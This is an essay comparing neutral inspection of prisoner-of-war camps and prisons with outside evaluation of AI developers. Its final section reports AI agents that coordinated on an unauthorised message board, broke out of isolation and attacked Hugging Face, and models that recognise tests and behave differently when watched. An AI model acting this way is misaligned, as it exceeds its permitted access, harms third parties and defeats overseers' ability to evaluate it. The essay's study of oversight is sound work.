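The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, has interviewed prisoners from both sides. Lederer (2026), in *Over 16,000 civilians detained by Russia during the war in Ukraine*, reports the totals a UN official gave Security Council members in August. The figures on sexual violence come from a September UN report, as summarised in The Insider's *UN documents 1,000 cases of sexual violence in the Russian-Ukrainian war* (2026).

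| UN findings | Ukrainian prisoners of Russia | Russian and other prisoners of Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war interviewed by August 2026 | 910 | 873 |
| Share reporting torture or ill-treatment | More than 95 per cent | About half |
| When it happened | Often repeatedly during captivity | Mainly during capture, transit and early interrogation |
| Share reporting sexual violence | 63 per cent (572 of 915) | 7 per cent (63 of 881) |
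| Where the UN could interview them | After release only | In Ukrainian camps |

Russia denies mistreating prisoners and accuses Ukraine of torture. The UN's figures are not perfectly comparable, because it interviews Ukrainians after they have gone home but Russians while they are still in Ukrainian camps, where they depend on their guards and some may have kept quiet. The UN also meets only those Ukrainians whom Russia has agreed to release. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of this size, particularly in the reports of sexual violence.

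Comparing places of detention within Ukraine's custody is more informative than comparing the two states. UN monitors found that conditions in Ukraine's official facilities generally complied with the law and had improved since 2022. Most of the abuse happened before men arrived there. According to NDTV's *'Rape, Shocks To Genitals': UN On Sexual Violence Horrors In Russia-Ukraine War* (2026), prisoners of Ukraine reported sexual violence at 10 official facilities and 55 unofficial or transit locations. For Russia, The Insider reports 83 official places of detention and 81 unofficial or transit ones.

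Ukraine lets UN monitors into all its prisoner-of-war camps, the head of their mission said in tportal's *UN dokumentirao uznemirujuće detalje silovanja tijekom rata u Ukrajini*. Its conduct is worst at capture, where no monitors are present. Abuse would probably have been concentrated there even if no monitor had ever entered a camp, because men are angriest and most eager for military information just after a fight, and the soldiers who capture a prisoner are not the staff who later guard him. The difference is therefore weak evidence that observation restrains captors, even though the government, the enemy and the threat of retaliation are the same in both places.

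Torture of prisoners in Russia began before the ICRC lost access to them. By November 2022 the UN had interviewed 159 prisoners held by Russia and 175 held by Ukraine, and had heard of torture on both sides, according to Global Issues' *Ukrainian and Russian POWs tortured and ill-treated* (2022). The ICRC still had occasional access to both groups at the time. OHCHR's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) records that several of the Ukrainians released in the winter and spring of 2025–26 said treatment had gradually improved since late 2024, although nearly all of those interviewed had suffered ill-treatment. The report gives no cause for the improvement. It began in the year of the ICRC's last visit and continued after the visits stopped, so the visits probably account for little of it.

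Prisoner exchanges may have contributed to this. The two governments have exchanged thousands of men, and a captor that intends to return a prisoner knows that he will be photographed, examined by doctors and interviewed, so exchange works as a kind of delayed observation. Yet exchanges have also made the abuse in Russian prisons widely known for years without ending it. In terms of the earlier model, exposure is close to certain, but Russia seems to think it would do little further harm. Russia is already under heavy sanctions, and many of the governments that condemn it are arming its enemy.

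Ukraine depends on those governments for weapons and money, so their disapproval could seriously harm it. It also wants living Russians to exchange for its own men. Either motive could lead it to run decent camps and invite monitors who will confirm that the camps are decent.

Russia seems to have little fear of retaliation, even though Ukraine holds thousands of its soldiers. Ukraine's Western backing makes an open policy of reprisals unlikely. The Ukrainian office for prisoners also claims, in UNN's *Ukraine responded to Russia’s accusations of allegedly delaying the exchange of prisoners* (2026), that Russia has shown no interest in getting its own citizens back. But the office represents one party to the dispute, and Russia has agreed to many exchanges.

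Camp visitors cannot prevent executions at the start of captivity. The UN has documented 129 such executions of Ukrainian prisoners, and a further 48 deaths in custody from torture, lack of medical care or inhumane conditions. A UN special rapporteur gave a much higher figure of 438 deaths in captivity, according to Ukraine's ombudsman in UNN's *The UN documented systematic torture and killings of Ukrainians in Russian captivity* (2026). That figure may include civilians and cases that OHCHR has not verified itself.

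Many families do not know whether a missing man is a prisoner. By the end of October 2026, the ICRC had registered 302,000 tracing requests from both sides and had given 19,000 families news of a relative, according to Vedomosti's *МККК получил более 300 000 запросов о поиске пропавших в украинском конфликте* (2026). Many of the missing must be dead, and the ICRC has counted preliminary requests since 2025, which raised the total. But Russia also appears to hold men it has not acknowledged. Stanovych's *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (2026) reports that about 1,500 captives whom Russia never confirmed as prisoners of war face prosecution. In one respect this resembles the Allied relabelling of 1945, because a captor that withholds prisoner-of-war status also withholds the visits that go with it.

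In a small sign of progress, Russia allowed Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, the Pope's envoy, to see Ukrainian prisoners in person in October 2026, according to Ukraine's ombudsman. Murdoch (2026), in *Pope’s envoy becomes first foreign representative to gain access to Ukrainian POWs*, calls this the first such visit since 2022, which cannot be right if the ICRC was visiting until 2024. A single visit also falls far short of the repeated private interviews that the ICRC requires.

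In November Russia and Ukraine met in Abu Dhabi and planned a large prisoner exchange, but by 2 December it had stalled. Russia's negotiator said he had offered to exchange 1,175 men for 1,175 and that Ukraine had accepted only 117 of the names on his list, as UNN's *The Russian side accused Ukraine of delaying a large-scale exchange of prisoners* (2026) reports. Ukraine called the accusation a provocation and said it was ready to proceed.

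### British and American prisoners in Germany

Prisoners did best where neutral visitors and the threat of retaliation were both present. Vourkoutiotis found mostly satisfactory conditions in this group. Racial ideology is an obvious rival explanation, since the Nazi leadership ranked the British and Americans far above Slavs and Jews.

In 1941 Germany captured about 1,500 Jewish soldiers from Palestine who were serving with the British army in Greece. It held them in an ordinary camp and treated them broadly like other British prisoners, and most survived the war. Germany had also captured tens of thousands of Jewish soldiers of the Polish army. It separated many of the enlisted men from their comrades, and most of them died. German ideology condemned both groups, so much of the difference must be due to the states they fought for. Britain could send parcels, appoint a protecting power and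 retaliate, while Poland could do none of these effectively. We cannot tell from this comparison which of the three mattered most.

The shackling crisis of 1942–43 shows both pressures in more detail. After British raiders tied up captured Germans at Dieppe and on the Channel island of Sark, Germany put 1,376 British and Canadian prisoners in shackles on 8 October 1942. Britain and Canada shackled the same number of Germans, and Germany then tripled its total. By that point, retaliation had left several thousand men shackled, and neither side had made a concession.

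Britain could not win such a contest, because Germany held many more British and Commonwealth soldiers than Britain held Germans. Switzerland, which represented both sides, proposed that they stop together, which gave both governments a way to stop without appearing to give in. Britain and Canada unshackled their prisoners in December 1942. Germany kept shackling prisoners until November 1943, though in many camps it became a formality. Fear for its own men had restrained Britain, but a similar fear had led Germany to start shackling prisoners.

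Officials in Berlin sometimes recorded why they held back. After the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, Hitler considered renouncing the Geneva Convention, and Goebbels wanted to kill captured airmen. Admiral Karl Dönitz and General Alfred Jodl advised against renunciation. Dönitz thought it would do more harm than good, and that Germany should take any necessary measures without announcing them, to keep up appearances abroad. By this time the western Allies held far more German prisoners than Germany held British and American ones, so a formal break would have exposed many German soldiers to retaliation.

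Dönitz's advice casts doubt on the restraining effect of both observation and the threat of retaliation. He cared about how Germany looked to outsiders, but he advised concealing abuse rather than avoiding it. Abuse was difficult to conceal in a camp that Swiss diplomats and ICRC delegates could enter. This is perhaps the best reason to think that the visits restrained captors more than the threat of retaliation would have alone.

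Historians disagree about whether neutral observation or the threat of retaliation did more to protect these men. Wylie and Crossland give the Swiss and the ICRC much of the credit for keeping brutality against them rare. S. P. MacKenzie's survey of prisoners in the Second World War gives more weight to each side's ability to retaliate against the prisoners it held. The two views are compatible, because Britain learned of the abuses it might retaliate for largely through the neutrals.

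### When good captors admit observers

A captor that means to treat prisoners well loses little by letting a delegate in, while one that tortures them has a strong reason to keep him out. Visited prisoners may therefore be treated better than unvisited ones even if the visits have no effect.

An invented example illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose that 50 of 100 captors mean well, and that 40 of them admit observers but only 10 of the other 50 do. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the well-meaning captors and 60 per cent of the others abuse their prisoners, whether or not anyone visits. Among the 50 captors with observers, 10 commit abuse (4 well-meaning and 6 others), or 20 per cent. Among the 50 without, 25 do (1 and 24), or 50 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a difference of 30 percentage points, even though the observers had no effect.

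Several of the historical cases fit this pattern. Ukraine opened its camps and mostly runs them lawfully. North Korea refused the ICRC while UN prisoners were dying in large numbers. Germany admitted delegates to the camps where it intended to roughly follow the convention and kept them out of the camps where it was killing people.

Captors do not always admit observers because they plan to treat prisoners well. In 1945 France admitted delegates to camps where prisoners were starving. The UN Command in Korea is a less clear example. It let delegates in because refusing would have been embarrassing, then tried to control their reports. At Abu Ghraib, a government admitted the ICRC and tortured prisoners in the same building. When a captor grants access for reasons unrelated to how it plans to treat prisoners, any later improvement is better evidence that the visits mattered. The French case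 is therefore stronger evidence than the whole record of well-run camps in Britain or the United States.

Comparing different periods under one captor also helps, because the captor's ideology stays the same. The Allies treated surrendering Germans worse after May 1945, when there was no longer a neutral observer and the Allies no longer feared retaliation. Russia tortured prisoners both before and after it shut out the ICRC. Such comparisons remove some rival explanations but introduce others, because other conditions usually change along with access. Food ran short in 1945 just as the Swiss left, and Russia closed its prisons to the ICRC in the third year of an increasingly bitter war.

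A captor's willingness to admit visitors may change under pressure. Germany gave American diplomats freer access to its camps by 1916, probably because it wanted the same access to its own captured men. Its government had not become noticeably kinder. Since a captor can open a camp for reasons other than good intentions, an outsider who sees that it has admitted delegates still has to find out what it expected to gain.

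## Statistical studies of access and detention monitoring

Researchers have also looked for patterns across many captors. Some have studied which governments and rebel groups admit observers, and others whether detainees fare better in places that observers inspect. Most of this evidence comes from civil wars and peacetime prisons, not from prisoner-of-war camps.

### Who lets the ICRC in

For *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law* (2013), Hyeran Jo and Catarina Thomson studied 103 civil conflicts between 1991 and 2006. They read the ICRC's annual reports to find out whether each government, and the rebels fighting it, had let delegates see detainees in a given year. They recorded no visits for Tajikistan's government in 1998, for example, because it told the ICRC that its law barred detainees under investigation from outside contact. They used ordered probit, a method for outcomes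 that fall into ranked categories, to estimate which characteristics were associated with more access.

Democracies were more likely to admit delegates, and so were governments that relied on foreign aid. Rebels were more likely to do so if they had a legal political wing, depended on support from the local population, controlled territory or received help from abroad. Peru's Shining Path never admitted the ICRC between 1991 and 1999, and two long-established Colombian groups, the FARC and the ELN, did so only once in that time. Jo and Thomson conclude that both governments and rebels grant access to gain legitimacy. Jo's later book, *Compliant Rebels*, extends the argument to the killing of civilians and the use of child soldiers.

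Access was also more common where the rebels were militarily strong. Jo and Thomson attribute this to strong groups' greater ability to negotiate and win recognition. But a strong rebel army can also capture more of the government's soldiers, so fear of retaliation might produce the same pattern. Jo and Thomson tested whether one side's decision to admit delegates influenced the other's and found little sign that it did, though they call this "a very rough test". They note that Morrow, in a statistical study of wars between states, also found weaker evidence of reciprocity over prisoners than over aerial bombing.

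The ICRC's reports often do not mention whether delegates saw any detainees, and Jo and Thomson counted such years as years without visits. This was reasonable because the gaps were not random, as the reports were more likely to cover strong rebel groups than weak ones. But it also means a small group in the mountains that the ICRC never managed to contact counts as having received no visits. Jo and Thomson tried to allow for this by including terrain and the intensity of the fighting in their models. When they used only the years with clear information, the result for legal political wings remained, the one for territory became weak and the one for foreign support disappeared.

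Futsuki and Sekiyama asked a similar question about governments alone in *Success Factors for Humanitarian Access* (2022), and included countries at peace.

| | Jo and Thomson | Futsuki and Sekiyama |
|---|---|---|
| Who and when | Governments and rebels in civil conflicts, 1991–2006 | Governments at war and at peace, 2009–2017 |
| What they assumed if the ICRC's report was silent | No visits that year | The same answer as the year before, though they dropped cases after a long silence |
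| Governments more likely to admit delegates | Democracies and recipients of foreign aid | Those at war and those with small economies; among those at peace, the less abusive and the more generous donors to the ICRC |
| What made no clear difference | Whether the other side had admitted delegates | How often a government urged others to stop abuses such as torture |

Futsuki and Sekiyama take the last result in their column as evidence that governments are not seeking international legitimacy when they admit the ICRC. That goes too far, because a government that criticises others at the United Nations does not necessarily depend on their approval, whereas one that relies on foreign aid usually does. The column's finding about small economies fits Jo and Thomson's account fairly well.

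They also found that governments that had been refusing access were more likely to grant it when the ICRC was delivering more aid to civilians in the country. Aid to places of detention made no detectable difference, and the evidence that high-level meetings helped was weak. A government may therefore grant access because it wants something else from the ICRC.

Neither pair of researchers measured how captors treated their detainees, so their results cannot show whether visits improve treatment. The results do give evidence of selection, the tendency of better captors to admit observers. Among governments at peace, more abusive ones were less likely to admit delegates. Futsuki and Sekiyama also cite research by Jo and Katherine Bryant in which more brutal rebel groups were less likely to grant access, possibly because they feared the International Criminal Court.

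Futsuki and Sekiyama found no such pattern among governments at war, which may mean that selection distorts wartime comparisons less. But their measure of access is crude, because they count a government as open if the ICRC saw even one detainee. Germany in the winter of 1941–42 counts as open by that rule, although no delegate could enter the camps for Soviet prisoners.

To measure the effect of visits, a researcher needs something that changes the ICRC's access to detainees but does not affect their treatment in any other way. This is difficult because it is hard to find an obstacle that keeps out only the ICRC. Terrain, for example, limits access, since delegates can reach some remote places of detention only by helicopter. But mountains also hinder the delivery of food and medicine, and visits by journalists and the guards' own superiors. If detainees in the mountains fared worse than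 those on the plains under the same government, any of these differences could be the reason, as could the lack of ICRC visits.

### Torture prevention in sixteen countries

In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver, Lisa Handley and a team of researchers compared both monitoring and the treatment of detainees in sixteen countries from 1984 to 2014. The physician Hans Draminsky Petersen describes their method in a critique, *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*. They sorted preventive measures into four groups (detention, prosecution of torturers, complaints and monitoring) and scored the law and the practice in each group against international standards. Their torture score combined the frequency, geographic spread and severity of torture, and excluded ill-treatment that fell short of torture.

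The strongest association with less torture was for good detention practice, such as holding nobody in secret, telling the family about an arrest and letting the detainee see a lawyer and a doctor promptly. The law itself mattered much less than police practice. Prosecution had the second-strongest association and monitoring the third, while complaints bodies had no measurable effect. Monitoring was associated with better results when inspectors could arrive unannounced and interview detainees in private.

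The Association for the Prevention of Torture, which funded the research, says the findings show that monitoring bodies "have a clear effect on reducing torture". The correlations support a more cautious conclusion, because when a dictatorship falls, the new government may stop torturing people and admit inspectors in the same year. The inspectors will then appear to have caused a change that the government began. Following the same countries for thirty years controls for fixed differences between them, such as geography, but does not solve this problem.

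The study, which ranked monitoring third, could also underestimate its effect. Petersen objects that Carver and Handley did not analyse how the different measures affect one another. Suppose inspectors visit a police station every week and check that each detainee has seen a lawyer. The police start calling lawyers, and torture falls. A statistical model that includes both factors may attribute the whole improvement to the lawyers, although they would not have been there without the inspectors.

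Some of the results apply better to police stations than to prisoner-of-war camps. A police suspect may be in danger for only a few hours, so an inspector who gives a week's notice is likely to arrive too late. Prisoners of war may be held for years, and a delegate can learn a lot from an announced visit if he speaks to them alone and returns later. The torture score also omits much of what wartime delegates dealt with, such as short rations, damp straw and late mail.

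### Newer inspectors

Carver and Handley's data provide little evidence about the main modern system of prison monitoring. The 2002 Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture requires each member state to set up a national body that visits places of detention. Only two of the sixteen countries had a working body at any point in the study period.

Heintze is studying whether the design of these national bodies matters. She hypothesizes that governments are more likely to improve detention when a monitor has stronger powers, visits more often and reports in more detail. She draws on the monitors' own annual reports, which is a problem because a monitor that visits often and writes at length will also record more violations. She also asks how states that create such a body differ from those that do not, a selection problem that also affects research on the ICRC.

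An independent evaluation of police custody inspections in England and Wales, published by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, concludes that inspections led to local improvements, although some recommendations were never carried out. This is useful evidence about how inspection works day to day, but inspectors visit every police force, so there are no uninspected forces for comparison.

### Why recorded abuse can rise as real abuse falls

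Any study that relies on reports of abuse has the further problem that observers change how much abuse gets reported. Suppose guards in a prison beat 200 people in the year before inspections begin, and one beating in 20 comes to light, so 10 are recorded. The next year, inspectors interview prisoners in private. The guards become more careful and beat 120 people, but one beating in four now comes to light, so 30 are recorded. Recorded abuse has tripled even though real abuse has fallen by 40 per cent.

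Recorded abuse is the number of beatings multiplied by the share that becomes known. In this example the share has risen fivefold, so the guards would have to cut their beatings by 80 per cent, to 40, to keep the recorded number at 10. A researcher who compared this prison's records with those of an uninspected one where guards still beat 200 people a year would conclude that the inspected prison was three times as bad.

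The figures are easier to interpret once inspections become routine. If inspectors still record one beating in four in the third year, and the recorded total falls from 30 to 20, the actual number of beatings has probably fallen from about 120 to 80. The first year of inspections is the worst one to use for a comparison, although newspapers and ministers are most likely to notice it.

The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that the same thing happened to human rights data worldwide. Investigators looked harder and counted more acts as abuses, so their reports hid a real improvement. Futsuki and Sekiyama use his index of killings and torture, which is meant to correct for this change.

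Observers can also make abuse harder to find. In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), Darius Rejali argues that where the public watches the police and prisons, torturers turn to methods that leave no marks. Recorded abuse may then fall while the suffering continues. Selection tends to make monitoring look more effective than it is, while fuller reporting makes it look less effective, and these errors may not cancel out.

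### A randomised trial in American jails

Random assignment deals with selection directly, because a lottery decides who receives inspectors first. In *The Hidden Health Care Crisis Behind Bars*, the economist Marcella Alsan and the legal scholar Crystal Yang (2025) reported on such a trial in 44 American local jails, which mostly hold people not yet convicted. Twenty-two jails, chosen by lot, received a generous subsidy to seek accreditation for their health care at once, and the other 22 received a smaller one to begin about two years later. The accrediting body, a non-profit commission, inspected each jail on site and wrote a report, and a committee decided on accreditation without knowing which jail it was judging. Staff also received training in the commission's standards.

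By the end of the study, 13 of the 22 jails in the first group had won accreditation. Comparing only those 13 with the control group would have reintroduced selection bias, since the better-run jails were probably the ones that finished. It is safer to compare all the jails that the lottery chose with all those it did not. On that basis, Alsan, Hull and Yang (2026), in *Innovative Investments in Local Jails*, estimated a reduction in deaths of about 60 per cent over twelve months, in a sample that had by then grown to 46 jails. The largest reductions were in preventable deaths.

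Deaths are harder to hide than beatings, but jails still under-report them. Alsan and Yang found a death rate in the control group three times the official estimate. Accreditation could have appeared to save lives if the inspected jails had only become better at concealing deaths, so the researchers also counted deaths in media reports and found a similar fall. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the study covered only 46 jails and few people die in any one jail in a year.

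The jails achieved this without hiring more staff. They screened new arrivals more thoroughly for drug withdrawal and suicide risk, and medical staff and guards communicated better. In *Can Accreditation Improve Quality?* (2025), Alsan and Yang add that better records made health care "more observable" to managers. Sheriffs generally do not want people to die in their jails, since a death can bring a lawsuit or lose them votes, but many knew little about medicine and could not easily see what their staff were doing. Similarly, a delegate can tell a captor's government about neglect that it would like to stop.

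Because of the lottery, the trial can separate the effect of accreditation from existing differences between jails that receive it and jails that don't, which none of the other studies can do. But it included only jails whose leaders had agreed to take part, so it provides no evidence about sheriffs who would have kept the inspectors out. It also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the inspection and how much from the training. It measured medical care and did not measure violence by guards.

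### From prisons to prisoner-of-war camps

Peacetime prisons are useful for studying what restrains a captor because no enemy holds the government's own soldiers. R in the earlier model of deterrence is therefore zero, and fear of retaliation cannot explain an improvement. The American trial is good evidence that observers can improve treatment without that threat, at least when the people in charge also want better treatment.

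In wartime that condition often fails. A sheriff answers to voters, some of whom have relatives in his jail, while a camp commandant answers to a public that may hate his prisoners. A jail can call an ambulance, but the commandant of Stalag III A could not find wood shavings for the floor. Conditions in civil wars are closer to those of a prisoner-of-war camp, but delegates have no treaty right to visit detainees in them, so an outsider can infer less from a refusal about the captor's attitude to the law.

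Small-scale randomisation would be possible even in a war. The ICRC's delegates in Germany in 1945 could have answered urgent complaints first and then drawn lots to decide which work detachments received routine visits. If camp doctors had recorded where each man worked, the main camps' sick lists could have been used to test whether fewer men came back ill from the visited detachments. Such a difference would have been better evidence that visits helped than many favourable reports.

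## Outside inspection of AI developers today

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) train new models and use them internally before anyone else can examine them. Governments must rely largely on what the companies tell them about how these models behave. A few outside evaluators now check the models, usually at the company's invitation.

A camp delegate tried to protect prisoners from their captor, while an outside evaluator mainly tries to protect people elsewhere from the company's AI systems. No enemy can retaliate against the company's own people, so R in the earlier model of deterrence is zero. Any restraint must come from regulators, courts, customers and investors, or from the company's own wish to find out what its systems are doing. That wish is often real. A developer can learn from an evaluator that its model is misbehaving, much as a government could learn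 from a delegate what its commandants were doing. The developer can also retrain the model or switch it off.

### Evaluators who come by invitation

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is probably the evaluator with the most experience inside these companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw "chains of thought", the working notes a model writes before it answers or acts. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, it accepts no payment for such work, though companies have given it free use of their models.

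METR has also published findings unfavorable to a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body whose mission, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with UK AISI and its American counterpart as voluntary. Inspectors from both bodies are therefore in much the same position as American diplomats in Germany in 1915, who had a government's backing but no treaty right to enter a camp.

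AI developers generally choose their own evaluators. In 1949 the Communist states objected to letting a captor choose the substitute for a protecting power, and the same objection can be made here.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task step by step. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

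OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, rather than the two days they had planned. The two sides agreed that the investigation would address seven questions, including which models had taken part, how the agents had worked together and whether they had concealed their actions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. METR thinks a full investigation should look for the causes in training and test the proposed fixes, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

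OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents had done, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Tracing the messages was similar to checking a captor's list against the capture cards that prisoners had filled in themselves.

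They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They could not test the model that had run about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The same model had run most of the remaining agents in the attack, which created a problem similar to that of a camp delegate who let an accused guard summarise the evidence. METR found that the model made frequent errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

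OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the published one. METR could state whether the redactions mattered, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

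METR also acknowledged that it needed good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders. It said these concerns had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. Marti and Lehner had a similar reason to be polite about the commandant of Stalag III A, though they did not mention it in their report.

Another exercise at OpenAI that summer had stricter terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI staff accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Doing so would have required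 something like a return visit.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

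*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in the negotiations that followed. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR would have roughly the same access as an employee. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers. The table compares the terms for METR and Apollo, based on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to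 assess AI safety*.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes in? | Six METR staff, with company laptops and office space | Six Apollo specialists |
| What may they examine? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, code and training records that bear on agreed claims |
| What may the company withhold? | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material that raises security, technical or intellectual property problems, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
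| Which staff may they talk to? | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo may suggest others |
| What may they publish? | Their own assessments, with narrow redactions that they may question publicly | Their own conclusions, though OpenAI may limit the evidence they print |

Neither arrangement provides for surprise visits, but long stays may partly make up for this. A company would find it harder to maintain a false impression for months than for a two-day visit on agreed dates. Anthropic compares METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, since a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

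Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

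Private conversations are the weakest part of OpenAI's scheme. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantial discussion. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee with a serious complaint would probably hesitate to make it on these terms, much as a prisoner would if the commandant had to be told before the interview.

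In October, OpenAI fired three staff members, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, two of them believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Its critics fear that its staff lack the kind of protection that the 1929 convention gave prisoners who complained.

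### Payment and redaction

Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing assessors having other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment, but it depends on companies for access and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation.

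An unpaid evaluator with good access may still be unable to show the public its evidence. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, under an arrangement that began before the September pledge. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal.

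Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted, "We redacted a lot." In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason has no real equivalent in the camps, where publishing a ration scale did not make anyone more dangerous. It is a reasonable argument, but it also suits the company, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing what was redacted.

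An outside reviewer can help if the company lets them see the full text. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it received unredacted internal material (METR, 2025). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy requires independent review of a significantly redacted risk report only if the model meets a very high capability threshold.

### Access by right

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission may evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts, and may demand access to the model and its source code. Its request must give reasons and a deadline, so the developer has notice. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission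 can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

These powers resemble the visiting rights of 1949 but add a penalty. However, they are meant for models on the European market, so they might well not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which was for research and not for release. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, and the public may learn less from an official evaluation than from a METR report.

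An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who returns each year can check whether a developer has kept the previous year's promises, though the developer will know roughly when to prepare. The audits' value will depend largely on who selects and pays the auditors, and on whether they can question staff in private.

### Who can act on a report

The developer is usually the first to act on an evaluator's findings. When OpenAI shut down a model that had attacked another company, it did not need METR's advice, but it could act on a METR finding in the same way. Wartime delegates rarely reported to anyone so willing to act, and never to anyone with so much control over the source of the danger.

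An evaluator such as METR cannot compel a developer to act on a finding, but others may be able to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating the industry. Six technology companies also signed an accord at the White House in September promising independent assessments, but it is voluntary. In the earlier model, A is therefore well above zero for these companies, though its size depends on whether governments use their powers.

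### Models that recognise tests

An evaluator also has to consider whether a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model may do this without any plan to deceive, because it may have learned in training that certain situations call for careful behaviour. The test can still resemble a staged camp visit, even if the company has hidden nothing.

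According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's account of the model, Claude had often remarked during Apollo's tests that it was probably being evaluated, so Apollo thought the tests would reveal little without much more work. In October, Apollo's chief executive told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) were getting worse, according to the *About Apollo* page.

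Evaluators can reduce the problem by looking at behaviour that nobody arranged for them. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should examine how a model changed during training as well as the finished product. Its work at OpenAI will cover what models have done in ordinary internal use. Similarly, a delegate who read a camp's sick lists for the previous six months had an advantage over one who only toured the infirmary.

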